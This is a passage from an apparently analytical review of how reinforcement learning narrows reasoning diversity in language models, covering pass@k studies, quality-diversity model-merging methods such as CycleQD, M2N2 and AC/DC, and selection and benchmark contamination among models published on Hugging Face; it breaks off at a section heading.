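Entropy usually falls as training goes on, and when it falls close to zero early, researchers speak of entropy collapse. Cui and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model's performance $R$ follows its entropy closely, with constants $a$ and $b$ for each model:

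$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

By this formula, performance rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Cui and colleagues traced the fall in entropy mainly to tokens that are already likely and also lead to above-average rewards. They proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which limit the updates on those tokens.

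Entropy is only a rough measure of useful variety. A model that uses a good strategy on 10% of attempts and a bad one on 90% has an entropy of 0.33. As training shifts the model toward the good strategy, entropy rises to 0.69 when the two are equally common, then falls to zero. Entropy can therefore rise even while selection is favoring the good strategy. It also includes differences in wording that are unrelated to the method.

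*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its models still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH-500 when they always picked the most likely next word. DAPO produced the 7-billion-parameter model with the best such score, 77.2%. With 64 attempts at each problem (pass@64), that model solved 92.6%, slightly fewer than the 94.0% for KL-Cov. Protecting entropy did not guarantee stability. In one run with Clip-Cov, the score fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as the model's answers ran up to the length limit and stopped including a boxed result.

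Yue and colleagues tested whether low entropy explains the missing solutions. They raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped a little at large k, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model. Sampling more randomly evidently doesn't restore strategies that training has made rare.

### Does training also add something?

Pass@256 falls when a model loses the ability to solve more problems than it gains, so the fall alone doesn't show how many it gained. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at the gains separately in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of competition problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. Some test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early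 in training, but a larger number that it had been able to solve became unsolvable. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder tests barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Some of the apparent gains must be chance. A model that solves a problem on 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing all 256, so the problem can look impossible before training and possible afterwards even if the model hasn't improved. A second experiment gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. If a model solves a problem even once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%, so more training on it can't raise the score much.

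The full method, BBG, gives the most weight to problems with no successes, less to those with one to three, and none to the rest. The table compares its results, in percentages, with those of the base model and standard policy-gradient training.

| Test | Base, pass@1 | BBG, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | Standard, pass@256 | BBG, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
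| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG avoided the usual loss on all four tests while achieving most of the gain in pass@1. There is less evidence that it expanded what the model could solve. The trained model only matched the base model on three of the tests, and its ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30. It is also unclear what the model learned from problems it never solved. With no correct attempt to reward, training could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which spreads probability over other answers. That could make solutions more likely that the base model already had at very low probability.

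GRPO gets even less from such problems. It compares each attempt with the average of its group, so if all the attempts fail, they all equal the average and the update is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to avoid this problem. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then continued with GRPO. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Evidently, a few outside examples can help a lot. But the new strategies may have come from the teacher, which would be consistent with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation.

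*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning applied directly to a much larger base model, with a trillion parameters and no outside teacher. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. *Ring-Zero* describes this as discovery followed by sharpening, and still treats what the model learned in pretraining as a firm upper limit. Some of the early rise could come from the model learning the required format for problems it could already solve, since the reward also covered format.

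Training may be more likely to expand the range of problems a model can solve when the model can act and see the results. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends pass@k to agents by also limiting their rounds of interaction. The trained agent's advantage became visible at k = 64 and came from a small set of problems at the edge of what the agents could solve.

Other work found little evidence that training adds new abilities. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short training runs mostly improved answer format. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under a checker that ignored format, so the model did get better at solving the problems. But the researchers also tested the base model on 29 GSM8K problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts.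 GSM8K is easy for this kind of test, so the result may not extend to problems at the limit of a model's ability.

Liu's paper states that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve, but the proof partly assumes this. It treats the model's strategies and their success rates as fixed, so training can change only how often the model uses each strategy. The theorem doesn't apply if training changes a strategy or combines two strategies into one that neither could replace, so it is compatible with the experiments in which training did widen the range.

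By late 2026, the dispute had narrowed to how often training adds abilities the base model lacked, and where those abilities come from. None of these studies shows a newly solved problem together with a new heuristic that the base model never used, and some of the gains could come from models making fewer slips. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that training helps on problems where a model's most common answer is right, and hurts on those where the right answer appears but is in the minority. Its practical advice, which is less controversial, is to report which problems a model can no longer solve after training as well as its final score.

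### When the loss matters

Losing variety is harmless if the lost strategies are useless or redundant. In the example above, training is meant to remove strategy C. Losing B is also harmless, as long as A works on every problem the model will be given. A user who takes one answer and cannot check it is better off with a model that always solves half the problems than with one that solves each problem 10% of the time.

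With a verifier, the more varied model is preferable, because a program can run it 64 times and keep the answer that passes. Losing variety also does more harm when selection is meant to continue. The top quarter of a normally distributed population averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If the variants' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, selecting the top quarter perfectly raises mean accuracy by 3.8 points. If the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.5, the gain is 0.6 points, and luck will mostly determine which variants score highest on a 200-problem test with a standard error of 3.5 points.

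A strategy that looks redundant can also become necessary when the problems change. To build an extreme case, Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with roughly equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. The questions were identical apart from the label. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B. The accuracy of a version with 27 billion parameters rose from 46% to 92% on one label and fell from 44% to zero on the other.

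Another experiment used years as labels. The researchers trained the model to imitate three characters, which answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. The characters made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the training examples. The second and third earn the same reward on questions dated 2025, but after reinforcement learning on those questions, the model still did poorly on questions dated 2026. We would expect this if the more common of two equally rewarded strategies wins, but the test would have missed a rare strategy anyway because the model always gave its most likely answer. Further training on questions dated 2026 improved the model's answers to them, so the third character had remained common enough for selection to bring it back. Accuracy did not improve on questions dated 2027, which none of the characters had answered.

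## Keeping different models alive with quality-diversity archives

Selection can bring back a strategy only if some member of the population still uses it, so a breeder may want to protect strategies that are currently losing. Quality-diversity search does this by keeping an archive of the best solution of each kind, so a strong solution of one kind can't displace a weaker one of another. In experiments with language models, this has kept populations varied and produced merged models that handle several tasks at once, but the gains over simpler methods are mostly small. Also, although the archived models differ in which tasks they solve, they may not reason differently.

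### One winner per cell

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced the best-known method, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). It needs a score and a few features, which describe what a solution is like and not how good it is. The features are the axes of a grid called the archive, and each cell of the grid holds at most one solution. The method repeats four steps:

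1. Pick a solution at random from the archive.
2. Change it to make a new one.
3. Measure the new solution's score and its features, which determine its cell.
4. If the cell is empty, put the new solution there. If it is occupied, keep whichever of the two scores higher.

Anything with a score and features can fill an archive. *DéjàQ* (2026), for example, uses one to store training problems for a single model.

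For example, an archive of variants that solve mathematics problems could use two features: how a variant usually starts a problem and whether it usually checks its answer.

| | Doesn't check | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up an equation | A, 62% | B, 66% |
| Tries small cases | C, 41% | empty |

Three new variants arrive. D sets up equations without checking and scores 64%, so it replaces A. E sets up equations, checks its answers and scores 65%. B scores higher in the same cell, so the archive discards E, even though E scores 24 points more than C. F tries small cases, checks its answers and scores only 38%, but its cell is empty, so the archive keeps it. The archive now holds B, C, D and F. Keeping the four highest-scoring of the six variants would have left B, E, D and A, all of which set up equations.

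The best score is still 66%, and the archive's average has fallen from 56% to 52%. Neither number shows that more cells are now filled, so researchers often use the QD-score, which is the sum of the scores in all the cells. It has risen from 169 to 209. Half of the next parents will come from variants that try small cases. Human trades stay varied in a similar way, because a mediocre violin maker doesn't have to compete with an excellent carpenter.

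An archive can also preserve a variant that scored well by chance, since the variant keeps its cell until another beats its inflated score. In *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) address this by retesting the variants in their archive from time to time.

Filling the cells takes many tests. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) proposes a way to use fewer, based on the idea that the winners in different cells have much in common and lie close together in the space of possible solutions. If this also holds for language models, merging two winners is a promising way to find a third.

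### CycleQD

In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (2024), Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI applied this idea to model merging. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct into three experts, one for writing Python programs, one for querying databases and one for operating a computer through typed commands.

CycleQD keeps one archive per task. Each archive uses its own task's score as the measure of quality and the other two tasks' scores as features. In the coding archive, a cell might hold the model with the highest coding score among those that solve about 30% of the database problems and 40% of the operating-system problems. Each feature is divided into 15 intervals, so each archive has 225 cells. The archives take turns supplying parents, so each had 400 turns in 1,200 generations.

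Each generation produces one child:

1. The program draws two parents from the current archive, favouring models that do well on all three tasks. A model with the best score on every task is about four times as likely to be drawn as one with the worst score on every task.
2. It merges the parents by averaging their task vectors. It draws the mixing weights at random, but with the published settings each parent usually contributes between 49% and 51%.
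3. It mutates the child.
4. It tests the child on all three tasks and enters it in all three archives.

The mutation uses a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple patterns, called singular value decomposition. Each matrix $\tau$ in the child's task vector is a sum of rank-1 patterns $u_i v_i^{\top}$ with strengths $\sigma_i$:

$$\tau = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

CycleQD's mutation randomly changes the strengths but not the patterns. The published formula multiplies each strength by a number between 0 and 0.3, which would shrink the whole task vector. But the paper describes this step as adding a perturbation, so the code may instead raise each strength by up to 30%. Either way, the mutation can emphasise one part of what the parents learned over another, but it can't add a pattern that their training never produced.

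CycleQD finishes by merging the best model from each of its three archives into one. All its published scores are for this merged model, so they don't involve voting. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for several objectives, favours merges that no other merge beats on every task.

| Model | Coding | Database | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
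| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 5.3 | 25.2 | 32.6 |
| Coding expert | 70.4 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 37.4 |
| Database expert | 65.8 | 42.4 | 28.5 | 45.6 |
| Operating-system expert | 66.3 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| One model fine-tuned on all the data | 67.3 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| Plain average of the experts | 72.9 | 24.7 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| Mixing weights evolved with CMA-ES | 69.3 | 41.2 | 30.2 | 46.9 |
| Mixing weights evolved with NSGA-II | 75.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
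| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |

On average score, CycleQD beat ordinary evolutionary merging by 5.5 points but NSGA-II by only 0.8. The coding test has about 200 problems, so its score has a standard error of 3 points. That error alone is enough to move the average by a full point, so the lead over NSGA-II could be chance.

Kuroki and colleagues also built the method up one part at a time.

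| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MAP-Elites, with fixed roles for the scores | 47.6 |
| Scores take turns as quality and features | 49.4 |
| The same, with random noise as mutation | 48.5 |
| The same, with mutation of the pattern strengths instead | 51.7 |
| The same, with preference for high-scoring parents | 52.4 |

Ordinary MAP-Elites scored less than a point higher than an average of the experts, which involves no search. Without mutation, CycleQD scored below NSGA-II, which didn't mutate the weights either. CycleQD's small final lead over NSGA-II therefore depends on additions that NSGA-II could perhaps have used too. None of these versions removes the archive, so the experiment doesn't measure what the archive contributes.

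### Skills without better reasoning

Kuroki and colleagues then tested the final model on tasks not used in selection. On two other coding tests, it scored 1.10 and 1.03 times as high as the original Llama model. It scored lower than the original on GSM8K (0.88 times) and on a pair of tests that the paper groups as general knowledge and reasoning (0.95 times).

Most of the damage came from fine-tuning. The three experts had fallen to between 0.82 and 0.93 on GSM8K before merging, and the merged model scored in the middle of that range. On general reasoning, it did much better than the coding expert, which had fallen to 0.57. Merging seems to have repaired some of the damage, but the selection process did not reward regaining mathematical ability.

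CycleQD selected for competence at particular kinds of task, such as writing a database query that runs. A habit such as checking a result before answering should help with arithmetic word problems as well as with queries. If selection had strengthened such a habit, we would expect GSM8K scores to rise, or at least to recover. The drop doesn't rule this out, because worse arithmetic or a change in answer format could hide a better method. MMLU, one of the two general reasoning tests, also largely measures knowledge. But because the model improved at coding and got worse at mathematics, the result looks more like specialisation than better reasoning.

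### Competition for problems and choice of mates

The grid is only one way to protect variety. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), also at Sakana AI, argue that good features are getting harder to choose as models and tasks become more complex. Their method, M2N2, instead makes the models compete for limited resources, as animals compete for food. Each training problem is worth one point, and the models that solve it share the point equally. If $s_j(\theta)$ is 1 when model $\theta$ solves problem $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $z_j$ is the number of models that solve it, then the model's fitness is

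$$f(\theta) = \sum_j \frac{s_j(\theta)}{z_j}$$

Suppose there are ten problems and four models. A, B and C all solve the same six problems, and D solves three others. A, B and C split the point for each problem they solve, so they get 2 points each. No other model solves D's problems, so D gets 3 points and is the fittest model despite having half the accuracy. But D can't take over the population. If a copy of D replaces A, the two copies get 1.5 points each while B and C get 3 each, so selection then favours B and C. As in PopuLoRA, a model's fitness depends on the rest of the population.

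M2N2 also chooses mates. It draws the first parent, A, according to fitness and the second, B, according to how well it makes up for A's failures:

$$g(A, B) = \sum_j \frac{\max\left(s_j(B) - s_j(A),\,0\right)}{z_j}$$

In the original population of four, D's attraction for A is 3 and B's is 0, because B solves nothing that A can't.

M2N2 merges the parents by picking a random point in the list of weights and swapping the mixing proportions after it. For example, if the child takes 90% from one parent before that point, it takes 90% from the other after it. The child can therefore inherit long stretches of weights almost intact, which reduces the variety lost to blending.

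Abrantes and colleagues merged WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model, with AgentEvol-7B, a model trained to act in simulated environments. They tested the merged models on GSM8K and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives each method's average over three runs.

| Model | GSM8K | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
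| M2N2 without mate choice | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without the random split | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

M2N2 had the best average score, 3.4 points above an ordinary genetic algorithm. Mate choice added only half a point, less than the variation between runs, though it helped more in an experiment with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. M2N2's child model can do both of its parents' tasks. It kept nearly all of AgentEvol's shopping ability but lost almost half of WizardMath's score on GSM8K, a mathematics test.

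MAP-Elites did no better than the genetic algorithm, which had no mechanism for preserving variety. MAP-Elites used the two task scores as its features, so its grid reserved cells for models that were bad at one or both tasks. Abrantes and colleagues saw the same problem in the digit experiment, where the features were accuracy on odd and on even numbers. Poor models stayed in the archive because no other models had similarly low scores. They made the archive more varied without providing better parents for new models.

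### AC/DC

A fixed set of problems limits what selection can reward. AC/DC, which Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, evolves the problems along with the models. The large language model Qwen2.5-72B writes tasks and the programs that mark the answers. Every five generations, it makes new tasks that are harder, easier or different, depending on how many current models solve the old ones. AC/DC discards tasks that no model can solve or that closely resemble earlier ones. Over 50 generations, it accepts about 1,000 tasks and rejects a similar number.

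AC/DC starts with a general model, a coding model and a mathematics model, all public and built on the same base. In each generation, it makes eight new models by merging and by adding noise to the pattern strengths, then keeps 16 in total. It also discards models that write gibberish.

AC/DC has no grid. It describes a model by a list of the tasks it solves, one entry for each of up to 250 current tasks. It then compares each model $i$ with every model $j$ that has a higher overall score, and measures what $i$ can do that $j$ can't:

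$$d_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,s_t(i)\,\bigl(1 - s_t(j)\bigr)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The weight $w_t$ is the share of models that fail task $t$, so rare abilities count for more. A model's novelty is the average of its three lowest values of $d_{ij}$, so it must differ from more than one better model to rate highly. AC/DC keeps the model with the highest overall score and fills the remaining places by novelty.

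After the last generation, it picks the three or eight stored models that together solve the most synthetic tasks. Dai and colleagues judge this group by its coverage, the share of test questions that at least one member answers correctly:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\max_i\,s_q(i)$$

Coverage is like pass@k, but with one attempt by each of k different models instead of k attempts by one model. Guessing also raises coverage. Abrantes and colleagues calculate that 20 random classifiers would cover 87.8% of handwritten digits. On four-option multiple-choice questions, four models that each picked a different option would reach 100%. Dai and colleagues therefore removed the options from four of their eight tests and had a language model mark the answers.

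The table compares the average coverage of eight evolved models with that of eight answers from simpler sources. The general model answers each question eight times with random sampling. In the seed experts column, the eight answers come from the three starting models combined.

| Model family | General model, 8 answers | Seed experts, 8 answers | AC/DC, 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 71.2 | 72.9 | 70.2 |
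| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4 | 75.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.3 | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 53.3 | 53.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | – | 61.4 |

Only DeepSeek shows a large gain. Dai and colleagues report an average lead of 2.0 points over the general model, but that average excludes Llama 3, where merging failed. Including it reduces the lead to 0.8 points. In all three Qwen families, asking the original experts several times did slightly better than evolving new models. The Qwen3 result is uncertain because it includes the experts' score of 95.4% on one programming test, 14 points above their score with three answers. If that is a misprint for 85.4%, AC/DC leads by half a point.

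AC/DC's eight models also beat much larger ones. They beat GPT-4o by an average of 3.0 points across the families other than Llama 3, but they had eight attempts per question and GPT-4o had one. With eight attempts, the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B also has higher coverage than GPT-4o with one.

A user needs one answer, and coverage doesn't provide a way to pick it. When a language model or a separate scoring model picked the final answer from eight candidates, AC/DC led the general model by 7.9 points with DeepSeek and by at most 0.5 with the Qwen families, but trailed it by 2.7 with Llama 3.

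Dai and colleagues compared AC/DC with CycleQD on Qwen2, leaving out one mathematics test. Eight AC/DC models covered 69.0% of the questions, and eight CycleQD models covered 65.4%. However, CycleQD selected on only 200 training problems from four sources. Eight answers from the ordinary general model also cover about 70%. Replacing the novelty rule with selection on overall score alone lowered AC/DC's coverage from 69.0% to 67.8%, so protecting variety seems to help a little.

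The evidence for evolving the tasks is weaker than it looks. On Qwen2.5, coverage was 3.6 points higher with evolving tasks than with a fixed set, but the population with evolving tasks was also bred for 45 more generations (50 instead of 5). Dai and colleagues took the fixed-set result from generation 5, just before the tasks first changed, because they assumed the population would have stopped improving if the tasks had stayed the same.

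### What counts as different

CycleQD and AC/DC describe each model by its results. If one variant solves problems by trying small cases and another by setting up equations, but both have the same scores on every task, CycleQD puts them in the same cell and deletes one. It can also keep two variants that use the same method but make different mistakes, because they can fall in separate cells.

The cells can also be too narrow to be meaningful. Going by the experts' published scores, the coding axis in CycleQD runs from about 56% to 81%, so each of its 15 intervals is 1.7 points wide, or three or four problems out of 200. Many neighbouring cells must therefore hold models whose scores differ only by luck.

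Test scores can be misleading about reasoning even without noise. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models that saw only the answer options still did better than chance. GPT-5 could usually infer which option they had picked from their written reasoning, but not whether it was right. An archive that used such a multiple-choice test as a feature could reserve a cell for a model that was good at guessing from the options.

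AC/DC's models differ in useful ways. In one run, one of the eight evolved models answered chemistry questions that none of the others could. There is less evidence that the models reason differently. In one of the paper's examples of varied answers, three models write the same algorithm in different code.

Guo and colleagues describe solutions by how they work, sorting programs by whether they use loops, recursion, functional programming or ready-made libraries. A simple program recognises these features from the code, and it was right on 93.5% of 200 samples that they checked by hand. The features reflect the solving method much more closely than a score does, although a loop and a recursive function can carry out the same algorithm. They combine these features with learned ones, which they get by converting each text into numbers that represent its meaning and compressing these to two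 dimensions. Learned features can separate texts by topic or wording as easily as by method.

Code is easier to classify than a written argument. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) asks a language model to place stories on scales such as romance to horror. Equal steps in the model's ratings did not match equal changes in the stories, so the researchers had to make the cells narrower near the ends of each scale.

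A language model could sort mathematical solutions in the same way. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge which correct solutions to the same AIME24 problem share a strategy. By this count, the paper's training method, ROVER, produced 6.8% more distinct strategies than GRPO. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asks four frontier models to solve a problem in several ways and to name each strategy and its key steps. Those names could label the cells of an archive, but a model that can list several strategies when asked may still use the same one whenever it isn't asked for alternatives.

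A judge also has to distinguish a new approach from a rewording of an old one. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a useful control for training experiments. One set of examples presents three mathematical approaches to each problem, and the other presents a single approach in three formats. Because the two sets otherwise have the same structure, comparing models trained on each can separate the effect of varied approaches from that of varied presentation.

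Letting a language model choose all the features hasn't solved the problem. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) reports that models easily suggest features that seem relevant, but have trouble finding ones that both drive exploration and produce useful variety. Its method therefore sorts each solution into several grids with different features. *QD-Rec* (2026) lets a language model decide whether each new entry in an archive of recommendations is novel. The archive kept growing, but its measured diversity hardly changed after about 100 evaluations, probably because new entries filled gaps between old ones without extending the range.

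None of these studies breeds model variants in an archive whose cells represent reasoning heuristics, although existing tools make this possible. A judge could read each variant's solutions to a fixed set of problems and record how often the variant checks its answers, works backwards or tries small cases. These frequencies would be the archive's features, and accuracy would be the score. The variants would still need to be tested on new problems with a different judge, in case they had only learned to write in a way that the first judge labels as checking.

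### What a population costs

CycleQD took about 410 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, not counting the training of the experts, while fine-tuning one model on all the data took about 200. Most of the extra time was spent on testing, because every child has to be tested on every task. The grid also grows quickly as tasks are added. Kuroki and colleagues tried adding a fourth task, answering questions about images. With the same settings, a fourth task increases the size of each archive from 225 cells to 3,375, so 1,200 children can fill at most about a third of them.

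AC/DC took about 324 hours and stored about 80 models, or about 4 hours per model. Training 80 specialists separately would take far longer. But testing eight new models on 250 tasks in each of 50 generations requires 100,000 answers, and testing all 80 stored models on 1,000 tasks to choose the final group requires another 80,000.

Using the population also takes a lot of storage and memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 80 of them need about 1.1 terabytes of storage. Keeping eight loaded takes 112 gigabytes of memory. Sampling eight answers from one model takes 14 gigabytes plus some working space, and for the Qwen families it gives nearly the same coverage as using eight models.

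Other methods keep variety with less compute or storage. CycleQD merges its winners into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than the original but loses the separate models that the archive preserved. PopuLoRA's variants are adapters that share one base model. Guo and colleagues evolve only a prompt, made up of about 32,000 numbers that a frozen model processes before each task. A thousand such prompts take up about 64 megabytes. They can steer the model towards different methods, but only ones it can already carry out.

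## Selection among the fine-tuned models people publish

Anyone can download a model from Hugging Face, fine-tune or merge it, and publish the result for others to build on. The models vary, and some have far more descendants than others, so the population could evolve without anyone directing it. There is little evidence that it evolves towards better reasoning. People mostly build on newly pretrained base models, and Hugging Face had to replace the tests in its main public ranking after signs that some models had been trained on the questions.

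### Family trees

People who publish a model can add a tag naming the model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these tags to reconstruct family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations (compressed copies) came directly from it. Of these 18, only two fine-tunes had descendants of their own. Some other lineages reached nearly 40 generations. The trees omit any relationship that the uploader didn't record.

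Laufer and colleagues compared relatives by their labels, not their weights. Each model has a list of tags for things like its licence, languages and task. They counted the terms in each list, gave less weight to terms that are common across the site, and treated the results for two models as vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

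The similarity is 0 if the models share no terms and 1 if they have the same terms in the same proportions. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

Random mutation would make children more like their parent than like each other. If each child has a 20% chance of changing a tag, and no two children change it to the same value, a child matches its parent 80% of the time and its sibling only 64%. Siblings can be more like each other than like their parent only if they tend to change in the same direction. If each child changes a tag with probability $p$, always to the same new value, it matches its parent with probability $1-p$ and its sibling with probability $(1-p)^2 + p^2$, which is larger only when $p$ is above one half. So in some families, most of the children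 must share the same changes.

Some of these shared changes may have little to do with the models. Fine-tuning software often writes part of a model's description automatically, so two people who use the same software will publish similar text. Siblings also share a tag that names their parent. The parent lacks this tag, so including it in the comparison would make siblings look more alike. However, the pattern also appears in the models' longer written descriptions.

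Several traits changed in a consistent direction. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, usually to a more permissive one. Laufer and colleagues found an order of the 20 most common licences that 84% of these changes followed. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include its terms, yet many descendants of Gemma models have MIT or Apache 2.0 licences, which contain no such rule. Some of these changes may break the original agreement. Descendants also listed fewer languages than their parents, often only English, and their descriptions were about half as long.

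A model's label can change without its behaviour changing. For example, a multilingual model fine-tuned on English text and tagged as English may still answer in French. These traits also don't measure reasoning.

The drift isn't evidence of selection, because changes between parent and child belong to the Price equation's transmission term. Measuring selection would require checking whether models with permissive licences leave more descendants than models with restrictive ones, which the study doesn't do.

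### Which models leave descendants

The population clearly meets two of Lewontin's conditions, since the models differ and leave different numbers of descendants. Heritable fitness is more doubtful. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights but not its parent's popularity, as the Granite tree shows. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the most used models are usually new base models that took a lot of computation to train, such as Meta's Llama 3. A new base model inherits no weights from the fine-tuned models already on the site, so if everyone moves to it, improvements in the older lineages are lost unless someone retrains them into the new model.

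What should count as fitness is also unclear. The number of descendants is closest to the biological meaning, and the model with the most descendants in the 2025 snapshot was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images. The most downloaded model was one that detects explicit images. Downloads measure use, and a model can be very useful without anyone wanting to modify it. Size and licence probably matter too, because a small model is cheaper to fine-tune and a permissive licence allows more uses. None of these measures reasoning, and Laufer and colleagues didn't compare the number of descendants with test scores.

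### The Open LLM Leaderboard

A public ranking could lead to more capable models having more descendants, if people chose high-scoring models as parents. Hugging Face built the Open LLM Leaderboard to run every model on the same questions under the same conditions, because developers' own scores were hard to reproduce. More than two million people visited it in ten months. The main table in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, last updated on 25 June 2024, has about 7,260 entries.

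Merging was an easy way to climb the ranking because it needs no training. Several top-ranked models came from more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. However, many ranked models saw little use, so a high rank didn't guarantee popularity. The leaderboard hid merged models by default, which users debated in a thread called *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*.

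One user in that thread guessed that contamination was spreading through merges of models that were themselves merges. This is plausible, because if one published model in 20 were trained on test questions, a merge with 16 unrelated ancestors would have a 56% chance of including at least one such model. Averaging dilutes what that model memorised, but someone who tries many merges and publishes the highest scorer will tend to pick one that retains it.

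Hugging Face found signs of contamination, particularly on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Both had ended up in some fine-tuning datasets. The program that scored GSM8K also stopped reading an answer at a colon, which penalised models that wrote long explanations. The ranking could therefore favour a model that had memorised answers over one that explained its reasoning.

In mid-2024, Hugging Face replaced all the tests with six harder ones, including graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and the hardest problems from MATH. It also stopped giving credit for guessing. If random guessing scores $r$ percent on a test, a model that scores $s$ percent now receives

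$$100 \times \frac{s - r}{100 - r}$$

so 40% on a four-option test became 20 points. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a report on the change, notes that some models moved by as many as 59 places. Five of the old top ten kept fairly stable ranks, so the old scores had measured something real.

Comparing scores on GSM8K and the hard MATH problems gives a rough check on whether the old ranking had rewarded mathematical reasoning. The two sets of scores were generally correlated, but some models with high GSM8K scores scored almost zero on the MATH problems, and others that had scored zero on GSM8K because of the colon did well. The models that did well only on GSM8K may have memorised it, or they may have been good at easy problems and bad at hard ones. They may also have lost marks for format, since the new test accepted only answers in a specific form, and Hugging Face found that wordy chat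 models sometimes did worse on it than the base models they came from.

Relabelling was a problem in the new version too. In a complaint titled *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, the user fblgit listed models that people had submitted as unmerged, even though they were described as merges in their own descriptions. On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard had been retired. Clémentine Fourrier, who leads evaluation at the company, puts its total at 11,000 models over two years.

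As one alternative, the post recommended Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Its questions are harder to memorise, but developers can still test many variants and publish one that scored well by luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that one company tested 27 private variants there before publishing one, which took second place.

The leaderboard provides no good evidence that public selection improved reasoning. It ranked finished models, and nobody tested whether models descended from high scorers reasoned better on new problems than those descended from low scorers.

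### Hendrycks's argument

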